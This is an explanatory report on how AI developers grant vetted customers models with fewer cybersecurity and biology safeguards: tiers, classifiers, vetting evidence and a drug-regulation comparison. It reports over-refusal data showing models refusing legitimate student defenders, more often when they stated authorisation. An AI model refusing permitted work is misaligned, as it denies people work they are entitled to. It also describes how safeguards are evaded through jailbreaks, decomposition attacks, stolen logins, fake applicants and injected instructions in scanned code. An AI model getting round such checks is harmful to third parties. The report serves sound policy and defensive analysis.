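# Vetted access to frontier AI models with fewer safeguards: deciding who qualifies, checking them, and withdrawing access

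## What vetted access is and how it came into use

Vetted access means that an AI developer gives approved customers a model that refuses fewer requests than the version sold to the public. Customers state who they are and what work they need the model for. The developer checks their answers and, if satisfied, loosens some of the safeguards on their accounts, which are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, opened such programmes for cybersecurity in 2026, and Anthropic announced a smaller one for biology.

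### How safeguards work on a hosted model

Both companies run their strongest models on servers that they or a cloud company control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore screen a request, hand it to another model, keep a copy of it or close the account that sent it. Developers don't have these controls over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

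The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of the clearly malicious requests that OpenAI trains its models to refuse. A developer can't simply switch off a trained refusal and has to train the model further to change it.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen a model's requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing one. These classifiers also check for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Classifiers are the easiest safeguard to adjust because a developer can turn one off for a single customer and leave it on for everyone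 else.

A developer must also decide what happens when a classifier fires. The system can refuse, or it can fall back to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does. Fable 5's fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Anthropic's Opus 5. Users see a notice when the switch happens.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Some attacks are spread across many requests that look harmless one at a time, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat the safeguards for all kinds of requests), and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

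*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test that separates the effect of a model's training from the effect of the classifiers that screen its use. The test used advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard running and 2.0% with the safeguards set for approved customers, for whom OpenAI removes the outer screening. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version with further training to refuse less, completed 95.0%. On requests of this kind, trained refusals do nearly all the blocking, so removing only the classifiers would barely help a penetration tester. The test covers the most sensitive security work, and OpenAI acknowledges that screening can be the obstacle on routine defensive tasks.

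### Why safeguards also block legitimate work

Capabilities that help both defenders and attackers are called dual-use. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards repairing it or using it to break in. OpenAI gives the example of the request "Find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from either a defender or an attacker.

A defender and an attacker can use the same words to ask an AI model to confirm that a software flaw can be exploited, and both want working attack code. The defender wants to run it against the company's own server before and after a repair to check whether the repair works, while the attacker wants to use it on servers whose owners haven't made the repair.

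OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes such a case, involving a real and critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The user requested documentation and a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the attack. With an ordinary account, GPT‑5.5 would return either a notice of possible cybersecurity risk or a polite refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. When an approved defender sent the same prompt, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit and instructions.

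In a follow-up prompt, the user asked the model to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT‑5.5 declined even for the approved defender and offered to help check systems the customer owned. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive variant for a narrower group, built the attack, tried it on a test machine and reported that it had broken in. The prompt contained no proof of who owned the live address. Vetted access relies on the provider's earlier approval of the customer in place of such proof, as OpenAI did here.

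*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that defenders who explained themselves in the prompt, a simpler approach than vetting, tended to be refused more often. The study used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system. When a student stated that the work was authorised, for instance by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the models refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the other prompts.

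That gap alone proves little, since students may explain themselves mostly when they ask for something delicate. Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation from refused prompts and resubmitted them, and the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be luck, because a refused prompt can succeed when resubmitted unchanged. The models also date from 2024, and the count of refusals includes vague answers as well as outright denials, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the likely cause remains, which is that attackers also claim to be security researchers, and a claim that anyone can type is weak evidence. Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation, such as an identity check on the account.

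Present safeguards stop some legitimate work. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, accepted that they would catch harmless requests, and reported that they fired in under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about the sensitive subjects. Biologists were affected much more, because at launch most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. When Anthropic later added a cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. By August, many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

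In biology, as in software, the same skill can be used to help or to harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies into the body. The models outperformed specialised protein models without specific training for the task. Anthropic points out that this skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

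### One underlying model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the full set of safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers could use it. Customers need permission to use Mythos 5, but both versions cost the same, at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

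The two products perform effectively the same in the 95% or more of sessions in which no classifier fires, but differ sharply in the rest. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests when its classifiers were set to block rather than fall back, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

Anthropic also lifts safeguards one field at a time. For biology, it planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, so that a researcher approved for virology would not also get help with hacking. Some requests stay blocked for everyone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval lifted blocks only on the dual uses.

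OpenAI's most permissive tier instead relies on models with extra training, which makes it harder to separate permission from capability. The first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was mainly a more permissive GPT‑5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. The full version, which OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced in June, was also better at attacks. On the ExploitGym benchmark, it turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of cases, against 25.95% for GPT‑5.5. Vetting for such a tier therefore has to be good enough for a model that is both more capable and more permissive.

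### From pilot to tiers: February to October 2026

OpenAI was the first to start, with a pilot named Trusted Access for Cyber that began on 5 February 2026 alongside its model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

Anthropic was more selective. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided against general release and gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

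A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI released GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and said it was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for wider access because risk depends on the user as well as the model, and because a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It favours deciding who qualifies mostly through clear criteria and automated identity checks. Anthropic, by contrast, was choosing partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. When it added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it estimated that for most of its partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

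Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other developers will have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had made a similar forecast in February, which included open-weight models. By this reasoning, vetted access gives defenders a head start but becomes less useful as other models catch up.

Fable and Mythos followed on 9 June, and a US export-control directive soon suspended access to both models for a time. By then, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described selective access as a strategy the two companies were converging on and a new source of power over who gets the best defensive tools.

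Anthropic's programme became more like OpenAI's in the autumn. It had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced this with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos models. Security teams apply for the tier that fits their work, and Glasswing members move to Specialized Access.

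OpenAI renamed its access programme in stages. In May it unveiled Daybreak as a broad cybersecurity initiative, and CyberScoop listed Trusted Access for Cyber as one of three levels within it. On 22 June OpenAI was still calling the programme Trusted Access for Cyber. On 10 August 2026 it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and called the route to them Daybreak Access in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A later OpenAI help page still explains that Daybreak Access is the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and a newer one is titled "Daybreak - Trusted Access".

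### How a REMS restricts a drug

Medicine has a longer record with products that help some people but are too dangerous to sell freely. The United States mainly handles them through the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, a programme that allows the sale of a risky drug only under set safety conditions. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2010) provides for one when it is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, oversees these programmes, and manufacturers supply much of the material. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* says the system replaced the choice between allowing a drug on the market and keeping it off with "more tiered, nuanced controls". Anthropic made a similar change between April, when it held Mythos Preview back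 from general sale, and June, when it sold one model in two forms.

The stricter programmes include what the law calls "elements to assure safe use". FDA's *What's in a REMS?* describes how these fit together. For a drug that causes birth defects, the prescriber takes training, becomes certified and agrees to counsel patients about the risk. Prescriber and patient sign an agreement, and the patient may have to join a registry that follows patients during treatment and sometimes afterwards. A patient who could be pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The pharmacy must also be certified, and its staff check that the prescriber is certified, the patient has enrolled and the test was done.

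According to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile, periodic assessments must cover how far the programme is meeting each of its goals and whether any goal or element needs to change. At least once a year, the FDA must also bring a drug with such restrictions before an advisory committee, which considers whether the restrictions assure safe use without undue burden.

Each part has a rough counterpart in the AI programmes:

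| Part of a REMS | Its job | Nearest counterpart in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | Judges the need and explains the risk | The developer's reviewer, who assesses the stated use, and the customer's administrator, who decides which staff get access |
| Certified pharmacy | Supplies the drug only after checks | The developer's own service, or a cloud platform with a link to the approved account |
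| Enrolled patient | Is known to the programme by name | The approved individual, or a named user in an approved organisation |
| Proof of safe conditions before each dispensing | Shows that this supply is safe now | Account-security checks, settings that switch reduced refusals on, and the classifiers that still run |
| Monitoring and registry | Detects harm during treatment | Retention of prompts and answers, and monitoring for misuse |
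| Periodic assessment | Tests whether the restrictions work | Revisions and public reports at the developer's discretion |

The prescriber has one of the weaker parallels in vetted AI access. A doctor is independent of both the patient and the manufacturer, and stakes a professional licence on the decision to prescribe. In an AI programme, the developer that approves the customer also sells to the customer, and the administrator who hands out access works for the customer.

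The AI equivalent of proof before each dispensing is weaker still. A pregnancy test establishes a fact about the patient on a given day. The AI programmes can check at the time of use that the right account is signed in with the right settings, but this doesn't establish whether the customer may lawfully attack a particular machine. OpenAI limits customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and Anthropic has applicants for Red Team Access confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both rules depend largely on the customer's word.

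Assessment is the part of a REMS with the weakest counterpart in vetted AI access. A REMS assessment has to measure how well the restrictions prevent the harm they target. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities its partners had fixed, which is a report on benefits rather than on how well the restrictions worked.

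The risks also differ in who is harmed. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, though there are exceptions such as birth defects, so a patient who understands the danger generally has good reason to follow the rules. Much of a REMS therefore consists of medication guides, counselling and signed agreements that help patients make an informed choice. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are third parties, such as a hospital whose records an intruder locks or people whom a pathogen infects. They signed no agreement and may never learn which model played a part. Telling the user about the risk does not protect them if the user intends harm.

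People who misuse a model can also adapt to its safeguards, whereas a drug's side effects do not change in response to a safety programme. The FDA can therefore learn from one year's injuries how to prevent the next year's. Anthropic expects people who stand to profit from cyberattacks to try to get round its safeguards. They can invent a security consultancy to fit the application form, or steal the login of a customer who has already been approved. The risk of stolen logins is one reason OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak members would need hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief cannot copy by tricking someone into typing a password.

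## Choosing what each tier unlocks

Before a developer can vet anyone, it has to decide which of its model's capabilities to open to everyone, which to restrict to approved customers and which to withhold from everyone. These choices determine how much harm a vetting mistake can cause. A wrongly approved customer who gains only help with analysing malware can do less damage than one who gains help with breaking into a power grid.

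This task is easier for drug regulators because a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) applies to a particular drug, which a pharmacist can identify from the label. AI capabilities have no labels, and they overlap. Explaining a software flaw leads to demonstrating it, and a good demonstration is a usable attack. Wherever the developer draws the line, a classifier or the trained model has to determine which side a request falls on.

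### What stays open and what stays shut

Both companies allow ordinary protective work without special access. Anthropic tells customers they need no approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. OpenAI expects its models to handle code review, patching and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) with the standard safeguards on.

Deciding who may use a model to find unknown vulnerabilities is harder, and Anthropic has changed its policy. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cybersecurity work when it launched in June 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that every customer could use the new public model to look for vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected its revised cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often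 per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

Source code and compiled programs are probably treated differently because different people tend to ask about them. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider who wants to attack a commercial product often has only the compiled version. This is only a rough guide to who is asking, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and malware analysts, who are defenders, mostly work on compiled files. Letting everyone search for flaws favours defenders only if they fix the flaws faster than attackers can turn them into exploits.

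In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious aim. A model can recognise some of these uses from the request, such as when a customer asks for a tool to flood a server. Extortion is harder to recognise because it depends on what the customer does after the break-in. For uses like that, the ban mainly gives Anthropic grounds to remove the customer afterwards.

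A flat ban also affects legitimate testers. Some companies pay testers to flood their systems with traffic to see whether they hold up, and under a ban those testers have to use other tools. OpenAI's policy instead forbids dual-use work that a customer does with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation covers. This wording allows unusual but legitimate tests, though the model rarely has access to the authorisation.

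### The two cybersecurity schemes compared

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI offered in late 2026.

| Tier | Work it permits | Models with fewer safeguards | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Organisations and individuals, with no default limit on users |
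| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | The same | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, building detection tools, incident response, checking patches | GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Organisations and individuals |
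| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | All of Blue's, plus GPT‑6 Astra, the GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models and GPT‑5.6 Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber needs separate approval | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions |

Anthropic's three tiers cover the same models but permit different work. Defense Access is meant for people who protect systems, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who report flaws for rewards. Red Team Access is for people whose main job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Users with Defense Access, the lower of these two tiers, may validate a vulnerability but may not develop exploits. That distinction is hard to apply because the usual way to validate a vulnerability is with a proof of concept, which is itself an exploit.

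Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as flight software, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test these systems, and must describe the work that Red Team Access still blocks. Running such a system isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators.

The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people could misuse the model or have their login stolen, but not how much each person does with it, which matters when one user can run many AI agents. Anthropic counts every administrator as a user. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it is back within the limit.

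OpenAI's tiers differ in the models they unlock as well as the work they permit. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but both GPT‑6.2 models keep their standard safeguards at this tier. A defender with Blue approval therefore has to choose between a newer model that refuses more and an earlier one that refuses less. This limits what an impostor gains from Blue, which is the easier tier to get and the only one individuals can apply for. It also gives defenders with no interest in attacking anything a reason to seek Red approval, because they want the better model.

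Anthropic took the opposite risk by letting individuals it approves for Defense Access use Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity. The remaining safeguards have to keep them from using it for red-team work.

Another weakness of tying permission to particular models is that models age quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, from the company's generally available line, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws when its safeguards were removed. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers could use, scored 78.3%. A programme that restricted Mythos but left Opus without safeguards would have given away most of the capability it meant to protect. OpenAI has to revise its list with every release, and the list already contains exceptions. For example, a Blue user whose organisation also holds Red approval gets fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Astra but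 not on GPT‑6.2 Astra.

OpenAI restricts access to its most permissive models further. Every organisation with Red approval can use GPT‑5.6 Cyber, but GPT‑6 Cyber requires another approval and a check of the customer's security setup. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and users of its coding app, Codex, then have to turn them on. An approved analyst can therefore spend most of the day under the same safeguards as everyone else, which leaves less time for a stolen session or a runaway agent to do unusual harm.

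### Finished outputs in place of a looser model

Many customers want secure software and do not need to talk to a model that can break into it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest with direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and much lower if users receive only a specific output such as a patch or a security alert.

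Claude Security, a scanning product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, lets users scan code with a Mythos model without giving them access to Mythos for anything else. The user picks a code repository, and the model searches it in the background. It returns a list of findings, each with the type of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. To carry out the fix, the user moves to Claude Code and works with whatever models the organisation already has. A person must approve every patch.

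Security companies can build similar products on Mythos. A repair tool might return a list of patches and offer no box in which to ask for an exploit. Anthropic sorts such offerings by how close the end customer gets to the model, and each one needs its own approval:

- In a managed service, the security company's own staff prompt the model and hand over finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
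- In an unconstrained product, customers could prompt the model themselves, and Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for these.

OpenAI also packages scanning and patching, in a Codex plugin, and points customers to Blue or Red for work outside it.

Finished outputs can still help an attacker, because both a report of a flaw and the patch for it reveal where the flaw is. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into an account. The extra danger is modest now that any customer can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. A malicious file in the scanned code could also contain instructions meant to redirect the model, so the developer still has to check that the model stays within its task. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures for this.

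Output-only products can't replace a permissive model for penetration testers, who need to try an attack, see what happens and adjust. They also suit cybersecurity better than biology, where the finished output, such as the design of a dangerous protein, can be the hazard. But they could serve hospitals and small firms that would otherwise apply for a permissive model, which would leave fewer customers to vet for direct access.

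### Gating categories of content

A tier loosens the safeguards for a whole line of work. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed finer-grained control, in which the system checks a user's credentials against the subject of each answer.

1. Experts divide a sensitive field into categories and rate the risk of each. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, breaks down into obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running specialised equipment. The experts judge how often each piece of knowledge serves harmless and harmful ends.
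2. The developer attaches a check to each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is free, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and detailed questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category.
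5. If not, it refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. When it is unsure of the category, it can let the model answer but record the exchange and review it more closely before the user sees it.

Wybitul's proposal targets decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. For example, a model would refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but it would probably explain which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which is part of the forbidden answer. The proposal requires a credential for the smaller question too, so rewording the request no longer helps.

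The approach depends on the third step, and Wybitul considers three ways of doing it. One is for a developer to train a separate model for each set of permissions, leaving out the knowledge that set forbids. This would resist attack well but might require dozens of models. OpenAI's Cyber models look similar but lack this protection, because the public models contain much of the same knowledge and only refuse to use it.

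The more ambitious method keeps one model and moves each category of knowledge into its own small module. The developer would first remove the knowledge from the model, then train a new model in which examples from each category could change only that category's module. A question about virology would switch on the virology module, which would trigger the credential check. An attacker who stopped the module from switching on would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody had tested the method for this purpose when Wybitul proposed it.

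Output classifiers are the practical choice because developers already use them and can adapt them quickly. But a classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and users can exploit the difference. Anthropic's programmes are a coarse version of this approach, with a few broad categories and one approval for each.

Wybitul argues that access controls are a strict improvement where models now refuse too much. If the system asks for credentials only when it would otherwise have refused, a legitimate user can either accept the refusal as before or verify and get an answer. The argument holds for users, but safety stays the same only if the checks stop nearly everyone with bad intentions, because anyone who passes can get answers that the model previously refused to give anyone.

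Where models now answer too freely, the scheme means honest users lose some of the access they have. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. But most of the burden would fall on biologists and doctors.

Some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers need, and dividing those steps into categories would not help. The certificates may not exist in a researcher's country, so Wybitul suggests manual approval in such cases. A system that ties names to sensitive questions creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance.

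### Biology

Anthropic has narrowed its biology safeguards. The classifiers released with Fable 5.1 fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than those at Fable 5's launch. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still go to Opus models, so scientists lose useful capabilities. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

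Approved scientists can get around the restriction through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them a Mythos model with safeguards meant for professional research but keeps the safeguards in other fields. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. In September, only the first participants had enrolled, and R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was telling life scientists that they could apply.

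OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers each institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* selects by purpose, providing free use of GPT‑Rosalind, a life sciences model, for defensive work such as watching for outbreaks, modelling epidemics and developing medical countermeasures.

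Neither company's public description says in much detail which biology its approved scientists can and cannot ask about. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a more explicit division. Their benchmark has 542 prompts, which 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand and checked in three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or getting past the screening that companies apply to orders for DNA. Models should refuse these to general users and to ordinary verified scientists. Only biosecurity specialists who test the safeguards might get access, after deeper vetting.
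- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts), named after the official term "dual-use research of concern", covers topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these to the public and answer them for verified scientists.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless subjects and general questions about risky ones. Models should always answer.

A separate tag marks prompts about Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that US health and agriculture authorities regulate. A developer could use the tag to let a virologist ask about laboratory methods in general, but not about applying them to the most dangerous organisms.

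Marshall and colleagues disagree with Wybitul about how much to restrict. They want to restrict a tiny fraction of biology, and would probably leave a general question about antibodies and viral surface proteins open to everyone. Wybitul would require a biosafety certificate for that question, since the answer could be one piece of a larger attack. The right choice depends on how much an attacker gains by combining ordinary answers. If the hard part is a few specialised methods, restricting only those methods loses little safety and spares most biologists the vetting. Textbooks and other AI models also answer many of the ordinary questions, which weakens the case for restricting them. Marshall and colleagues warn that people can put the same question to several models and use any that will answer, so they want developers to share a minimum standard.

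Wrongly admitting one user may do more harm in biology than in cybersecurity. An exploit stops working on each machine that is patched, and backups can restore damaged files. A pathogen that passes between people can keep spreading after the authorities find its source, and a vaccine takes much longer to make than a software patch. Closing the user's account doesn't remove their knowledge of a laboratory method they have already learnt.

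How much a model adds to a user's ability to do harm depends on who the user is. According to R&D World, Anthropic separates models that could help someone with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons from models that can stand in for human experts in creating new threats. Anthropic puts Fable 5.1 in the lower category. Vetted scientists already have the basic background, so the higher category matters more when judging how much harm a rogue one could do. But an impostor or someone using a stolen login could be a novice, so even a model in the lower category is a concern.

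Physical work is still an obstacle. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' laboratory work on virology tasks. However, the models showed signs of helping with some steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Models have also improved a great deal since. The result is some reason to worry less about an impostor with no laboratory, but little reason to worry less about one with both equipment and training.

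Tiers are easier to design for biology in one respect, because outside bodies already supervise much of the dangerous work. Governments certify laboratories to handle high-risk pathogens, and Wybitul would use those certificates as credentials. A certificate shows that someone other than the applicant has looked at the building and the people, and the developer can ask the certifying body about a request that looks odd. Penetration testing firms can also hold outside accreditation, from schemes such as CREST, but the client, not the accreditor, gives permission for each test.

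Laboratory approvals are limited evidence because they cover the handling of organisms and have little bearing on what a scientist may ask a computer. A researcher who designs proteins entirely in software may have no laboratory to approve. An approved laboratory also has the equipment an attacker would need, so its approval is evidence of the means to do harm as well as of oversight. Approval works best as evidence for requests that match the approved project, and much less well as grounds for access to everything in virology.

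### Few broad tiers or many narrow ones

Broad tiers are easier to use because applicants can tell from a short description where they belong, and reviewers have fewer distinctions to make. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. But a broad tier gives most customers more access than they need. Someone who only analyses malware also gets help with validating vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Team plans can't separate one user from another, so everyone in the organisation gets Defense Access, including people who do no security work.

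Narrow tiers reduce this surplus but create more boundaries, and a model or classifier will make mistakes at each of them. Anthropic already warns approved customers that its safeguards may block work their tier allows. Real jobs also cross categories. A team responding to a break-in may need to read the intruder's malware, reproduce the flaw it used and test a repair in one night. If each step needed its own permission, customers would apply for all of them in advance and end up with as much access as a broad tier would have given them.

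Customers have other reasons to ask for more access than they need. They don't know what work they will have next month, and a refusal during an emergency is worse for them than filling in a longer form. If an applicant qualifies for a lower tier, Anthropic grants it while reviewing the rest of the application. This helps defenders who need access quickly, but it also means that an organisation loses little by asking for Red Team Access first. In late 2026, high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Some of that demand may come from teams that Defense Access would serve.

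Applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access have to describe what the tier below won't let them do. A developer could ask the same of anyone who wants to move up from a defensive tier, and check the answer against the requests its safeguards had blocked on that account. For an ordinary security team, that record is better evidence of need than a forecast. The check wouldn't suit a penetration testing firm, which clearly needs the offensive tier from the start.

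A customer can also get much of the precision of narrow tiers by giving its staff different levels of access. Anthropic advises firms to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks, Red Team Access to testers, Defense Access to other security staff and the people who work alongside them, and none of these to everyone else. This depends on the customer's administrator, who may find it simpler to give everyone the highest tier the firm holds, though the user caps limit this for the two upper tiers.

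In cybersecurity, two or three tiers based on the kind of work seem enough, with output-only products below them and a separate approval for the few most dangerous capabilities. Biology justifies finer divisions, at least at the top, because a mistake could do far more harm than in cybersecurity and because the lists of regulated pathogens give developers boundaries that biologists already know.

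## Deciding who qualifies

After deciding what each tier unlocks, a developer has to choose which applicants to admit. It most wants to know whether an applicant intends harm, but no document proves that, so it asks about things it can check and treats the answers as indirect evidence. An application has to establish who the applicant is and whether they need the capability, can use it competently, have permission to test the systems concerned, and can keep the access secure.

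Good evidence on one question is often irrelevant to another. For example, a hospital may be what it claims to be but protect its accounts only with passwords that someone could guess, and a highly skilled penetration tester may have no client.

### The evidence for each answer

Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Knowing an applicant's name lets the developer check their other answers, though it proves little about their honesty. Anthropic tells applicants that the name on each piece of evidence should match the person or organisation being verified. It asks for links it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

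Applicants show need by describing their work, and a developer can compare that description with public records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of advanced computing power. Customers would declare their line of business, the workloads they plan to run and where they will run them, and the provider would look for mismatches with official records. The paper acknowledges that shell companies can evade this check and treats it as one layer of enforcement. In vetted AI access, the check would catch a furniture importer that asks for help with exploits. It would do little against a fraudster who registers a security consultancy in order to apply, because the company's records would match its application.

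An applicant's need for a permissive model matters even if they are honest, because each new account adds a login that could be stolen. Someone with little use for the model gains too little to justify that risk.

Applicants can show competence with certificates, published research and reports of past tests. This is weak evidence of intent, because a skilled attacker can produce some of it more easily than a mediocre defender. It is still worth requesting, because skilled users get more good out of the model and careless ones can take down the system they are testing. There is less reason to request it for defensive work, where mistakes tend to do less damage. For Defense Access, the only proof of skill Anthropic asks for is a description of the applicant's security work.

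Permission to test a system is harder to establish in advance because each test needs its own. An application can show only that the applicant routinely gets permission. This is easier for in-house teams, because their employers own most of what they test. Anthropic first approves testing firms for internal work, then requires them to apply separately to serve customers. Independent bug bounty research (finding flaws for rewards offered by the software's owner) counts as internal work if the researcher follows the bounty programme's published rules, which are a form of permission that a reviewer can read.

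The security question covers intruders who might take over an honest customer's account. Anthropic requires more controls at each tier:

- Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at sign-in, and the replacement of API keys (the credentials that programs use) at least every seven days.
- Red Team Access also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing, accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks.
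- Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

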